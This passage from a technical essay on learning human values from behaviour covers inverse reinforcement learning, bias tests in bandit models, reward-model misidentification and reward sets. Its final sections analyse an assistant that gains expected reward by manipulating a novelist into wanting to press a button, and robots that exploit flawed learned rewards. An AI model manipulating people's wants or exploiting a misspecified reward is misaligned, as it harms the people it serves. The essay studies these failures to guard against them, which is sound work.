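| Estimates her chance of winning from | Her cards and the shared cards | Bob's behaviour |
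| Calls if the estimate is | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |

The first program might estimate Alice's chance of winning at 0.999 and the second at 0.1, and both would call. Anyone who could read the code would know which Alice was playing. Watching more hands would also help, because when Bob looks nervous the first program still calls and the second folds. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that we could learn what a human Alice wants by observing her in other circumstances, such as when she knows Bob's cards. They add that we make a great many normative assumptions whenever we interpret other people's behaviour this way.

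Reading an agent's code doesn't fully separate the explanations either. If a program estimates how much money each action would lose and picks the action with the lowest estimate, we would normally say that it wants money, but someone could say that it wants to lose money and always chooses badly. To reject that description, we have to assume that an agent wants whatever its internal workings are organised to bring about.

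Reading the programs also depends on knowing what their variables mean. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* considers a program that combines two estimates:

$$P_{\text{win}} = a\,h_1(\text{cards}) + (1-a)\,h_2(\text{Bob's behaviour}).$$

The number $a$ sets how much weight each estimate gets, and Alice calls if the total is above 0.5. The first estimate, $h_1$, rises with the quality of her hand, so it is fairly clear what it measures. The second is harder to interpret. Suppose $a$ is 0, $h_2$ drops when Bob looks confident, and Alice folds. If $h_2$ is her estimated chance of winning, she folds to save money. But perhaps she thinks Bob is a bluffer whose confidence means that he has poor cards. A low $h_2$ then means that she expects to win, and she folds in order to lose to him. (At one point the essay has $h_2$ rising with Bob's confidence, but then she would call.)

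Observing how $h_2$ changes with experience would help separate the explanations. If Bob looks confident and then turns out to have good cards, and $h_2$ is lower the next time he looks that way, $h_2$ is probably an estimate of Alice's chance of winning. This interpretation would be more convincing if $h_2$ also rose when her cards were better.

The essay's other example is the word game Codenames. Bob says "aquatic" to get Alice to pick "dolphin". Alice has a map of how closely Bob associates words with each other, but the map is so bad that she picks "New York", presumably because it is on the coast. Each round makes the map worse. Perhaps she is trying to win with a terrible map, or perhaps she is trying to lose with a good map of what Bob doesn't mean. The first explanation becomes more plausible if the map is part of a larger model of Bob that Alice uses whenever she sees or thinks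 about him.

*Figuring out what Alice wants part II* argues that if an agent's internal structure is rich enough and well connected to the world, only a few interpretations of its symbols make sense. Brain scans could help narrow the interpretations for people, since they show to some extent how a brain handles particular concepts. This is a reasonable hope for beliefs, because researchers can compare a supposed estimate of Bob's cards with his actual cards. They have no similar check on wants. If a smoker's brain contains both a craving for cigarettes and a plan to quit, a complete map would show both, and someone would still have to decide which one counts as what the smoker wants. But the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis would be more plausible if researchers found that one part of the brain stored values and another used them to plan.

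### Changing what happens to the person

An experimenter can also interfere and see how the person reacts. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) work out when this would let an AI system distinguish a user's preferences from the effects of a bias. Their user faces a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice. Each option, or arm, $k$ gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability $\mu_k$ and otherwise 0. The user tries arms and learns from the results, while the observer sees only which arms she picks.

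The user's beliefs about each arm's chance of success follow a Beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(A, B)$, with mean $A/(A+B)$. Each success she perceives adds 1 to $A$, and each failure adds 1 to $B$. She chooses by Thompson sampling, drawing a random number from each arm's distribution and picking the arm with the highest draw. This makes her try uncertain arms occasionally but settle on good ones. She reasons soundly from what she perceives, so any bias is in her perception.

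With a fixed bias, she perceives a real success as a success with probability $u$ and a real failure as a success with probability $v$. An unbiased user has $u = 1$ and $v = 0$. To the biased user, arm $k$ seems to pay with probability

$$\nu_k = u\mu_k + v(1-\mu_k).$$

If $u$ is 0.9, $v$ is 0.3, and two arms really pay with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, they seem to her to pay with probabilities 0.60 and 0.78. Biechy and colleagues prove that she chooses exactly as an unbiased user with the same starting beliefs would if the arms really paid at those apparent rates. Because the two start with the same beliefs, they pick each arm with the same probability in the first round. Whichever arm they pick, they have the same chance of recording a success. Their records therefore have the same distribution after one round and, by the same argument, after every later round.

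A method that uses only choices cannot tell these two users apart, so it will misclassify at least one of them at least half the time. This is true even when the bias reverses the user's ranking of the arms. With $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.8$, the arms that pay 0.5 and 0.8 seem to pay 0.55 and 0.40, so she tends to settle on the arm that pays 0.5. A simplicity prior would usually make matters worse, because describing the biased user takes two extra numbers.

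In simulations, Biechy and colleagues trained standard classifiers on 10,000 histories of each kind of user, with up to 800 choices per history. The classifiers were right 50.0% of the time. This confirms the theorem in the setting the proof already covers, so it adds little evidence about real people.

The theorem also differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's in what the observer knows. The biased user and her unbiased twin live in different worlds, and an observer who saw the rewards from the arms could eventually tell which world the user was in. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already knows the world and the whole policy, and still can't choose between planner-reward pairs. Interventions can therefore show an observer more of how a user responds to events, but they can't separate two pairs that predict the same response to every event.

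#### A test for confirmation bias

A person with confirmation bias discounts evidence against what she already believes. In the model by Biechy and colleagues, such a user always perceives successes correctly. If she expects an arm to pay with probability $\tilde\mu$, she notices a failure with probability at most

$$C(1-\tilde\mu)^p,$$

where $C$ is positive and $p$ is greater than 1. With $C = 1$ and $p = 2$, she notices up to a quarter of failures when she expects the arm to pay half the time, but at most 1% when she expects it to pay 90% of the time.

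This kind of bias can reinforce itself, because the more confident she is in an arm, the fewer of its failures she notices, which makes her more confident still. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if she is doubtful enough about the other arms at the start, she has a positive chance of choosing an inferior arm forever. They simulated users who began with a high opinion of an arm that paid 50% of the time, while another paid 80% of the time. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, the user became locked onto the worse arm. Over 1,000 rounds, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones.

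The observer can detect such a user by making her favourite arm fail. In the strict version of the test, the observer forces her to choose the arm for $m$ rounds and makes it pay nothing each time. Suppose she starts at $\text{Beta}(5,1)$, so she expects the arm to pay 83% of the time. After 16 failures, an unbiased user is at $\text{Beta}(5,17)$ and expects 23%. A user who perceives every failure as a success is at $\text{Beta}(21,1)$ and expects 95%. The observer then lets her choose freely and calls her biased if she picks the same arm again. In the gentler version, the observer lets her choose freely throughout and makes the arm fail whenever she picks it. An unbiased user soon stops picking it, while a biased one continues.

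Biechy and colleagues prove that the strict test can achieve any chosen error rate, provided the user is already confident enough in the arm for the given $C$ and $p$. Their formula guarantees an error rate of 10% after 260 forced failures, but far fewer were enough in simulations. The table gives the number of rounds needed to classify 95% of users correctly when $p$ is 2. The second column is calculated from the formula above for a user who starts at $\text{Beta}(5,1)$.

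| $C$ | Failures a biased user notices at first | Rounds, strict test | Rounds, gentle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 3,600 | 16.1 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 12 | 18.0 | 33.9 |
| 4 | 1 in 9 | 23.7 | Not reached within 600 |

When $C$ is 0.01, an unbiased user experiences an average of 9.6 failures in the gentle test and 16.1 in the strict one. But these users are extremely biased. The gentle test doesn't work even for someone who at first misses eight failures out of nine, because each failure she notices makes her less confident and more likely to notice the next.

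The test can also miss a fixed bias. If $v$ is 0, the user and her unbiased twin both record every forced failure correctly, and Biechy and colleagues prove that no pattern of forced failures can then separate them. Forced failures can separate them if $v$ is above 0. With $v = 0.3$, a user who starts at $\text{Beta}(5,1)$ mistakes about five of 16 forced failures for successes and ends up expecting the arm to succeed about 45% of the time, while her twin expects 23%. They don't calculate how reliably an observer could detect this difference. They leave open which interventions would identify such a user and whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias.

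Their observer can only take rewards away. By the same reasoning, an observer who could also guarantee a success would expose many users whom forced failures do not. A user with $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0$ would miss one guaranteed success in ten, while her twin would notice them all. Every fixed bias has either $u$ below 1 or $v$ above 0, so in principle one of the two interventions would always have an effect. The observer would still need to know the user's starting beliefs and how she chooses.

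#### Results with a language model

Biechy and colleagues repeated parts of this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Given only the choices, it performed at chance, with an accuracy between 48.8% and 50.7%. When it was also given a record of the interventions, its yes-or-no answers were right 68% of the time for the strict test and 55% for the gentle one after 256 rounds. Its stated confidence was more informative than its answers. In the strict test, it gave a biased user a higher confidence score than an unbiased one in up to 92% of pairs, so the scores contained evidence of bias, but the model's threshold between yes and no was in the wrong place.

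They also had the model play the user. They gave it a track record that made it more or less confident of success, showed it a result, and asked what had happened. It always reported successes correctly, but it reported some failures as successes, and did so more often when it was more confident, up to 35% of the time. Confirmation bias predicts this pattern, but the bias here was far weaker than in the simulated tests. The best fit had a $C$ of 36 and a $p$ of 1.17, which suggests that the gentle test would probably miss a user like this.

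#### What the test assumes

In the mathematics, the reward an arm delivers is what the user wants, and any difference between that reward and the one she perceives is an error. This makes sense for an investor who overlooks her losses. But suppose someone keeps going back to a restaurant that critics dislike and enjoys every meal. If her goal is to enjoy her dinner, her perceived reward is her real reward and she has no bias to correct. A test could show that her opinion doesn't respond to the quality of the food, but it couldn't show whether her opinion should.

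Interventions can also change the person instead of revealing what she already wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an assistant that overrides someone's behaviour so that she acts to maximise a new reward. She may still be rational but want something new, or she may want the same things as before but no longer be able to pursue them. Both readings fit everything she does before and after the override. In the bandit test, someone who gives up on an arm after several failures may have learned that it is bad, or may be tired or annoyed. Biechy and colleagues suggest randomised controls to separate these possibilities. They also say that 16 forced failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, and that identifying a bias doesn't by itself make the user better off.

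### Watching someone learn

People's early choices are often mistakes that they later correct. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from watching someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. The viewer experiences the reward of each film she watches, but the observer sees only her choices.

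In one of their models, she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. If her total loss after $T$ choices is at most $\sqrt{T}$, for example, then after 10,000 films it is at most 100, or 0.01 per film. The observer can then do nearly as well as she does by predicting, at each step, a reward of 1 for whatever she chose last and 0 for everything else. If her total loss is at most $f(T)$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from acting on these predictions is at most $1 + f(T)$.

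This works because she ends up making good choices and the observer copies them, but the predicted reward is almost the same as the degenerate one that says she wants only to do whatever she does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer isn't guaranteed to learn much more. A viewer who watches a thriller every night is a no-regret learner whether she loves thrillers and dislikes everything else or likes all films equally. Whatever method the observer uses, the error in the whole reward function never shrinks for one of these viewers, so the observer would not know what to recommend if there were no thrillers left.

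In their other model, she is noisily rational about her current estimate of each option's reward, and these estimates approach the true rewards over time. Even after she has learned the true rewards, she sometimes picks her second or third choice, so the observer can estimate the rewards by counting how often she has chosen each option and taking logarithms. Suppose she has picked thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror films 10%. The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently she picks the better option. If $\beta$ is 1, thrillers are worth $\ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69$ more to her than comedies, and comedies are worth $\ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10$ more than horror films.

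Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound the total error of this method. If her own total error grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the average error approaches zero. The bound is loose when she rarely chooses one of the options, because it divides by the probability of the least likely one. If she watches a horror film one night in a thousand, this multiplies the bound by at least 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method can also predict the choices of such a learner with a total error that grows at about the same rate, but they haven't proved it.

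The observer has to know $\beta$, and $\beta$ can't be negative. If $\beta$ were −1, the same choices would mean that she likes horror films most and thrillers least. So a model that allows her to make mistakes at first still needs a normative assumption. In both models, the assumption is that people's choices increasingly reflect what they want.

That assumption is sensible for films but fails for the users caught in the confirmation trap. An observer who took them for no-regret learners would conclude that the 50% arm was the best available, and each further choice would seem to confirm it. The assumption is also wrong for habits that strengthen over time. Someone who goes from an occasional cigarette to twenty a day would seem to be finding out how much he likes smoking, even if he wishes he could quit.

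## What to penalise when learning values, and how to check the result

Engineers also make normative assumptions, sometimes without noticing, when they decide which part of a model to penalise for complexity.

### Where the complexity goes

Let $L(p,R)$ be the number of extra bits needed to record a person's behaviour when we already have the predictions of the pair $(p,R)$. A pair that predicts her perfectly has $L = 0$. A learner that penalises only the reward looks for

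$$\min_{p,R}\; L(p,R) + \lambda K(R).$$

If the learner can also choose the planner, penalising only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, because the planner can contain all the complexity without penalty. Ng and Russell's penalty avoids this only because they fix the planner in advance.

Penalising only the planner gives

$$\min_{p,R}\; L(p,R) + \lambda K(p),$$

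and the complexity moves into the reward, so that everything a person does counts as something she wants. The engineer can prevent this by limiting what rewards may depend on. If the invented diner's reward can depend only on the dish, the learner has to use the planner to explain why she switches to cake at the counter. But this assumes that where she orders doesn't matter to her.

The diner's five readings show how much the placement matters. These are their lengths in symbols, in the language used earlier:

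| Reading | Planner | Reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| She follows a fixed routine and wants nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| She wants to obey her routine | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Her tastes change at the counter | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| She wants to eat healthily but gives in at the counter | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| The negation of the healthy reading | 5 | 1 | 6 |

If we count only the reward's symbols, the fixed routine ties for first place with the negation, and the healthy reading ranks below its own opposite. If we count only the planner's symbols, the fixed routine ranks first, but only because one symbol describes her whole policy. If her policy took 100 symbols to describe, the routine's planner would also take 100, and the two readings on which she never makes a mistake would rank first with 2 each.

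The engineer can penalise both parts:

$$\min_{p,R}\; L(p,R) + \lambda K(p) + \mu K(R).$$

When both weights are 1, this is close to the simplicity prior. It returns a degenerate pair unless the intended pair is the shortest, as it would be under the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. Even if that hypothesis is true, the two weights must be almost equal. Suppose the intended pair has a planner of 600 bits and a reward of 400, and no shorter program generates the policy. The fixed routine needs perhaps 1,020 bits, nearly all of them in the planner. With equal weights, the intended pair wins by 20 bits. If reward bits are weighted 10% more than planner bits, the intended pair's penalty rises to 1,040 and the routine wins. If planner bits are weighted 4% more than reward bits, the intended pair's penalty is 1,024 and obedience wins, because nearly all its bits are in the reward. An engineer who tunes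 the two weights separately could easily set them further apart than this.

The remaining option is to penalise departures from a stated model of human choice, $p_0$:

$$\min_{p,R}\; L(p,R) + \lambda\, d(p, p_0) + \mu K(R),$$

where $d$ measures how much the planner differs from $p_0$. The near-rational start that Shah and colleagues used has a similar effect. If the planner is free to vary, this is the only one of the four objectives that reliably makes the negated pair expensive. A planner that aims at the opposite of what a person wants is very far from any sensible $p_0$.

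This penalty tends to make the learner interpret persistent mistakes as wants. If $p_0$ is perfectly rational, obedience involves no departure, so a learner with a small $\mu$ will choose it. Requiring the reward to stay the same over time helps. Suppose a student plans every Sunday to revise on Monday, then watches television instead. If her reward can depend on the day she is choosing, the learner can treat her as fully rational but wanting different things on Sunday and Monday. If her reward has to stay the same, a learner that treats her as rational can explain each reversal only as noise. Suppose each reversal takes 2 more bits to describe this way than with present bias, and that present bias adds a 20-bit penalty for departing from $p_0$. The learner will then favour present bias after more than ten reversals. This result depends on the engineer's assumption that the student doesn't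 really change her mind overnight, and an error in $p_0$ can still distort it, as the work on misspecification showed.

### Reward models that learn the wrong feature

A learner with the right planner can still choose the wrong reward from among those that fit. This happens with neural reward models, which engineers train on comparisons. A judge sees two pieces of behaviour, $A$ and $B$, and picks the better one. The network gives each a total reward, and training makes the judge's choices as probable as possible under the formula

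$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

This is noisy rationality, so the engineer has fixed the planner. But many settings of the network may fit the same comparisons, and training favours some of them even without an added penalty.

A linear model with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose the true reward equals $x$, and a second feature, $z$, happens to equal $3x$ throughout the training data. Any weights with $w_x + 3w_z = 1$ fit perfectly. If training starts with both weights at zero and reduces the squared error by gradient descent, every step changes them in the ratio 1 to 3, because the features have that ratio in every example. The weights end up at $w_x = 0.1$ and $w_z = 0.3$, which have the smallest sum of squares of any that fit. Then 90% of the predicted reward comes from $z$, which doesn't affect the true reward. A preference for short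 descriptions would favour using only one feature, so this built-in preference is a different kind of simplicity. Deep networks can have such preferences too, but they are much harder to calculate.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested reward models on three simulated robot tasks. For each task, they added varying amounts of random action to a well-trained policy to produce good and bad attempts. A simulated judge compared 52,326 pairs of attempts using the true reward. They trained a small network on these comparisons, then trained a robot for a million steps to maximise the network's reward.

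| Task | Test comparisons the network got right | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots were successfully maximising the learned reward. In the reaching task, the network gave the robot's useless behaviour an average score of 45.0 and successful behaviour only 3.4.

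In the feeding task, most attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a low signed difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions, when it should have used the absolute distance. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A penalty on description length would favour the same mistake, since a signed difference is shorter to write than an absolute one and fits the attempts almost as well if the spoon nearly always stays in front.

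The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training data, speed was slightly correlated with success, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This weight had little effect at the speeds in the data, but the robot could spin fast enough to get more reward from speed than from reaching the target.

Tien and colleagues also found that removing irrelevant features from the input greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help the feeding robot, because the misleading feature was the position of the spoon, which the network needed. Larger networks were not reliably better. When the network couldn't observe the food, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, although a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information. They also tried penalising the robot for straying from the behaviour in the training data, but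 it learned to exploit the penalty and did even worse.

On the scratching task, no change worked until the researchers gave the network a feature that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. They suspect that the network relied on correlations involving just a few variables and so failed to learn a rule that involved many. This would be a form of simplicity bias, but the experiments don't establish its cause. The researchers penalised large weights and stopped training early, and either could have contributed. Their networks were also tiny by current standards and took a robot's joint angles as input, so the failure rates don't apply to the reward models that developers now use for language models.

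Accuracy on new comparisons is a poor test for this failure because those comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data. In experiments with noisy judges, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy and less training data. Direct measurements of the distance between the learned and true rewards were also mixed. On the training states, the rewards learned from noisy judges were closer to the true rewards than those learned from a perfect judge, but they were further away on the states that the robots went on to visit.

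A correct reward model doesn't remove the risk entirely. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right. Agents can confuse running to the right with getting the coin, even though they receive the true reward throughout training.

### Keeping every reward that fits

Instead of picking one reward, a learner can keep all the rewards that fit. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for a group of people who share a reward but are all imperfect at pursuing it. For each demonstrator $k$, the engineer declares a limit, $\epsilon_k$, on how far her behaviour falls short of the best. The learner keeps

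$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}) = \Big\{ r : \max_{d}\, r^\top d - r^\top d_k \le \epsilon_k \text{ for every } k \Big\}.$$

Here $d_k$ lists the share of time the demonstrator spends on each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The maximum is over all policies. Rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, so that a limit such as 0.2 has a fixed meaning.

Suppose two students have the same values, and both value an evening of revision at $r$ and an evening of television at $1 - r$. One watches television every night, and the engineer declares that her choice falls short of the best one by at most 0.2, so $r$ can't exceed 0.6. The other revises every night, and the engineer declares a shortfall of at most 0.1, so $r$ is at least 0.45. The learner keeps every value of $r$ from 0.45 to 0.6, which leaves open whether revision or television is better.

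The declared limits are normative assumptions, but much weaker ones than a full model of the planner. They rule out the interpretation that the first student always does what she hates most, because she would then fall short by 1. They can never rule out a flat reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and use further rules to pick an informative reward from the set.

Adding a demonstrator provably never enlarges the set. The set always shrinks if the new person spends a share $\alpha$ of her time on actions that nobody has yet demonstrated and her limit is below $\alpha$ divided by the number of state-action pairs already covered. For example, if ten pairs are already covered and she spends half her time on new ones, a limit below 0.05 is enough.

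They also bound how badly the remaining rewards can misjudge the truly best behaviour, $d^*$. Under any reward in the set, $d^*$ falls short by at most

$$\min_{(d,\epsilon)} \big\{ \lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + \epsilon \big\},$$

where the minimum is over all mixtures of the demonstrators. If revising every night is truly best, the second student already does it, so the bound equals her limit of 0.1. The lowest reward in the set, 0.45, reaches this bound exactly. A second theorem doesn't need a demonstrator close to the best. It is enough that for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit rules it out, which requires limits that are nearly exact. By contrast, they construct cases in which a maximum-entropy method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators both keep a fixed error, however small this bound becomes.

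All these guarantees assume that the declared limits don't exclude the true reward. If revision is actually worth 0.7 to the students, the first student falls short by 0.4, twice her declared limit. The learner would still return a range of 0.45 to 0.6 for the value of revision, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. If the set were empty, the engineer would know that the limits were inconsistent, but a non-empty set may still exclude the true reward.

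#### Averaging over the set

Software that keeps a set of rewards still has to decide what to do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare ways of deciding when the environment changes. A best-case method picks any reward that fits and relies on luck. A worst-case method chooses the behaviour whose largest possible regret is smallest, and can be too cautious. They prefer to minimise the average regret. A policy's average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward, or centroid, so the software only has to plan for the centroid.

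An average needs weights, and equal weights are hard to define. Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this can favour some policies before any observations. In their example, an agent can stay in one room or move permanently to another, where two activities are available. If only the long run matters, staying is best when its reward is the highest of the three, which happens a third of the time. Two policies keep the agent in the first room, differing only in what it would do in the other, and each gets a probability of 1/6. The two policies that move the agent get 1/3 each. The prior favours moving because the second room has more options.

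They replace this prior with one that limits the value of each state and how much worse each action can be than the best one. This gives every policy the same weight in the environment where the learner observed the agent. For an agent that behaves optimally, the centroid in the states it visits is then, after rescaling,

$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent takes action } a \text{ in state } s, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

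On those states, this equals the degenerate reward $R_\pi$, under which a person wants only to do whatever she does. For an agent that maximises reward plus entropy, the centroid is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which also scores an action by how often the agent takes it. A learner that treats all policies alike and averages over everything that fits has no basis for preferring one goal over another as the explanation for the actions.

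In simulations, Lazzati and Metelli observed an agent on a 10 by 10 grid, then reversed the controls, so that the command to go left moved the agent right. Planning for the centroid produced behaviour that repeated the agent's old commands as far as possible. If the agent had been trying to get somewhere, those commands would now take it the wrong way. They note that earlier researchers had found that $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ can fail in new environments, but they defend it as the best choice on average when the learner has no further information.

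The new prior is also neutral only in the original environment. Suppose an agent is in a room with two buttons, neither of which moves it, but in a new environment the second button moves it permanently to another room. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the prior no longer gives the two policies equal weight. If both of the prior's limits are set to 1, pressing the first button gets about 40% of the weight and pressing the second about 60%. This is one constructed example, and the bias could be larger or smaller in other environments. Lazzati and Metelli also assume that the learner knows the planner, and their method so far works only in environments small enough to list every state.

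### When the learner can change the person

Keeping several rewards is usually safer than betting on one, but it can be dangerous if the software is able to change what people want. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann work out what an assistant could gain from the override described earlier, which makes someone act to maximise a new reward, $R^a$. If the assistant gives a small probability $\epsilon$ to the reading that she now wants $R^a$, and otherwise assumes that she still wants her old reward, $R$, the expected reward from overriding her is

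$$\epsilon V^*_{R^a} + (1-\epsilon) V^{\pi^a}_R.$$

The first term is the most she could get from the new reward. The second is the value of her new behaviour under her old reward. Because the assistant can choose $R^a$, it will gain most by choosing a want that is very easy to satisfy.

For example, suppose a woman is writing a novel, which is difficult, and can earn a reward of at most 10 over 1,000 steps. By constantly manipulating her, the assistant could get her to press a button all day instead. If she then wanted to press it, she would earn 1 per step, or 1,000 in total. The assistant assigns a 2% probability to her then wanting to press it. These invented numbers assume that pressing the button is worth 0 to someone who wants to write.

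| | She still wants to write (98%) | She now wants the button (2%) | Expected reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| Override her | 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |

An assistant that maximises expected reward will override her, and would do so even if the button harmed her, as long as the harm was less than about 10.2. An assistant that minimises the largest possible regret would also override her, because missing out on 1,000 counts for more than losing a novel, however unlikely it is that she wants the button. An assistant that maximises the smallest reward she could end up with would leave her alone.

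Armstrong and Mindermann say that any prior that matches our intuitions would make $\epsilon$ very low. A simplicity prior might not. The learner can describe a change in what she wants using her old reward, the new one and a rule that switches between them when the assistant intervenes. It can describe a change in her behaviour but not her wants using the same three parts, with the switch in the planner. The two descriptions should be about equally long, which would put $\epsilon$ closer to 50% than to 2%. The expected reward from overriding her would then be about 500.

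If the person is irrational, the assistant can gain from overriding her even when it knows exactly what she wants. It could turn the procrastinating student into someone who always revises when that serves her goals, which would increase her own reward by 0.2 a night. Armstrong and Mindermann define an override as putting someone in a situation where her behaviour has high regret by her own reward. By this definition, the assistant overrides her if it leaves her to procrastinate, but not if it makes her perfectly rational. They admit that their framework doesn't yet include mental integrity or self-determination.

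An engineer could require the assistant to judge every action by what the person wanted before it intervened. That would protect the novelist, but it would also prevent the assistant from counting any benefit when someone comes to love music because of lessons it arranged. The engineer would still have to decide which changes in what people want are acceptable.

### Checks before using a learned reward

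An engineer who has inferred a reward can first repeat the inference in a different description language, for example by changing the features, the units or the sign convention. In the linear example, measuring $z$ in units nine times as large reduces its share of the predicted reward from 90% to 10%. For the diner, replacing one symbol of the language reversed the inferred preference. If the answer changes, the data didn't determine it. An answer that stays the same is less informative, because all the languages tried may share a bias. For instance, every ordinary programming language makes the three degenerate pairs short.

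The engineer can also negate the reward. If the learner inferred the planner too, she should negate both. The new pair will fit the behaviour as well as the original, so she should compare their description lengths. If the lengths differ by only a few bits, or their order reverses in another description language, there are no good grounds for choosing between the reward and its negation. If the planner was fixed in advance, the negated reward will fit badly, but this shows only that the assumed planner determined the reward's sign.

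One question with an obvious answer, such as whether the person wants to avoid a burn, is enough to tell a reward from its complete negation. But that answer won't reveal a reward that is right about pain and reversed about food. If ten parts of the reward could each have the wrong sign, there are 1,024 combinations, and the engineer needs at least one reliable answer about each part. Even with all ten signs right, the engineer wouldn't know how much the person cares about each thing.

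A more demanding test is to take rewards that fit the data equally well and compare them in new environments. The engineer keeps several of these rewards, finds the best behaviour for each, and scores that behaviour under all the others. Both readings of the student imply that she should revise if she has to give up nothing to do so, so software can act on either reading in that case. They differ on what she should do on an ordinary evening before the exam.

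Optimising each reward is important because it finds situations that a tester might not think of. Few people would test a feeding robot with the spoon behind someone's head, but a robot that maximises the signed difference will move it there. A rival reward based on absolute distance would give that behaviour a very low score, which would alert the engineer to the problem. These tests should be run in simulation, since on a real robot the first sign of a problem may be the arm moving at full speed. The test can't detect a mistake that all the rewards share. If they all treat a smoker's habit as something he wants, they will all give a high score to keeping him supplied with cigarettes.

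The engineer can save a lot of effort by asking the person about cases where the rewards disagree. If 1,000 rewards remain and each question divides them in half, ten accurate answers will identify one. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, it provides only about 0.28 bits, and the engineer needs at least 36 answers. Asking the same question in different words and on different days will reveal some of the unstable answers, but not a mistake that the person makes every time, such as overestimating how much she will enjoy a promotion.

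The engineer should also question the novelist before the assistant has had any chance to influence her, and record her answers. If the assistant has already persuaded her to press the button all day, she may well say she likes it. These early questions should include which changes to herself she would welcome.
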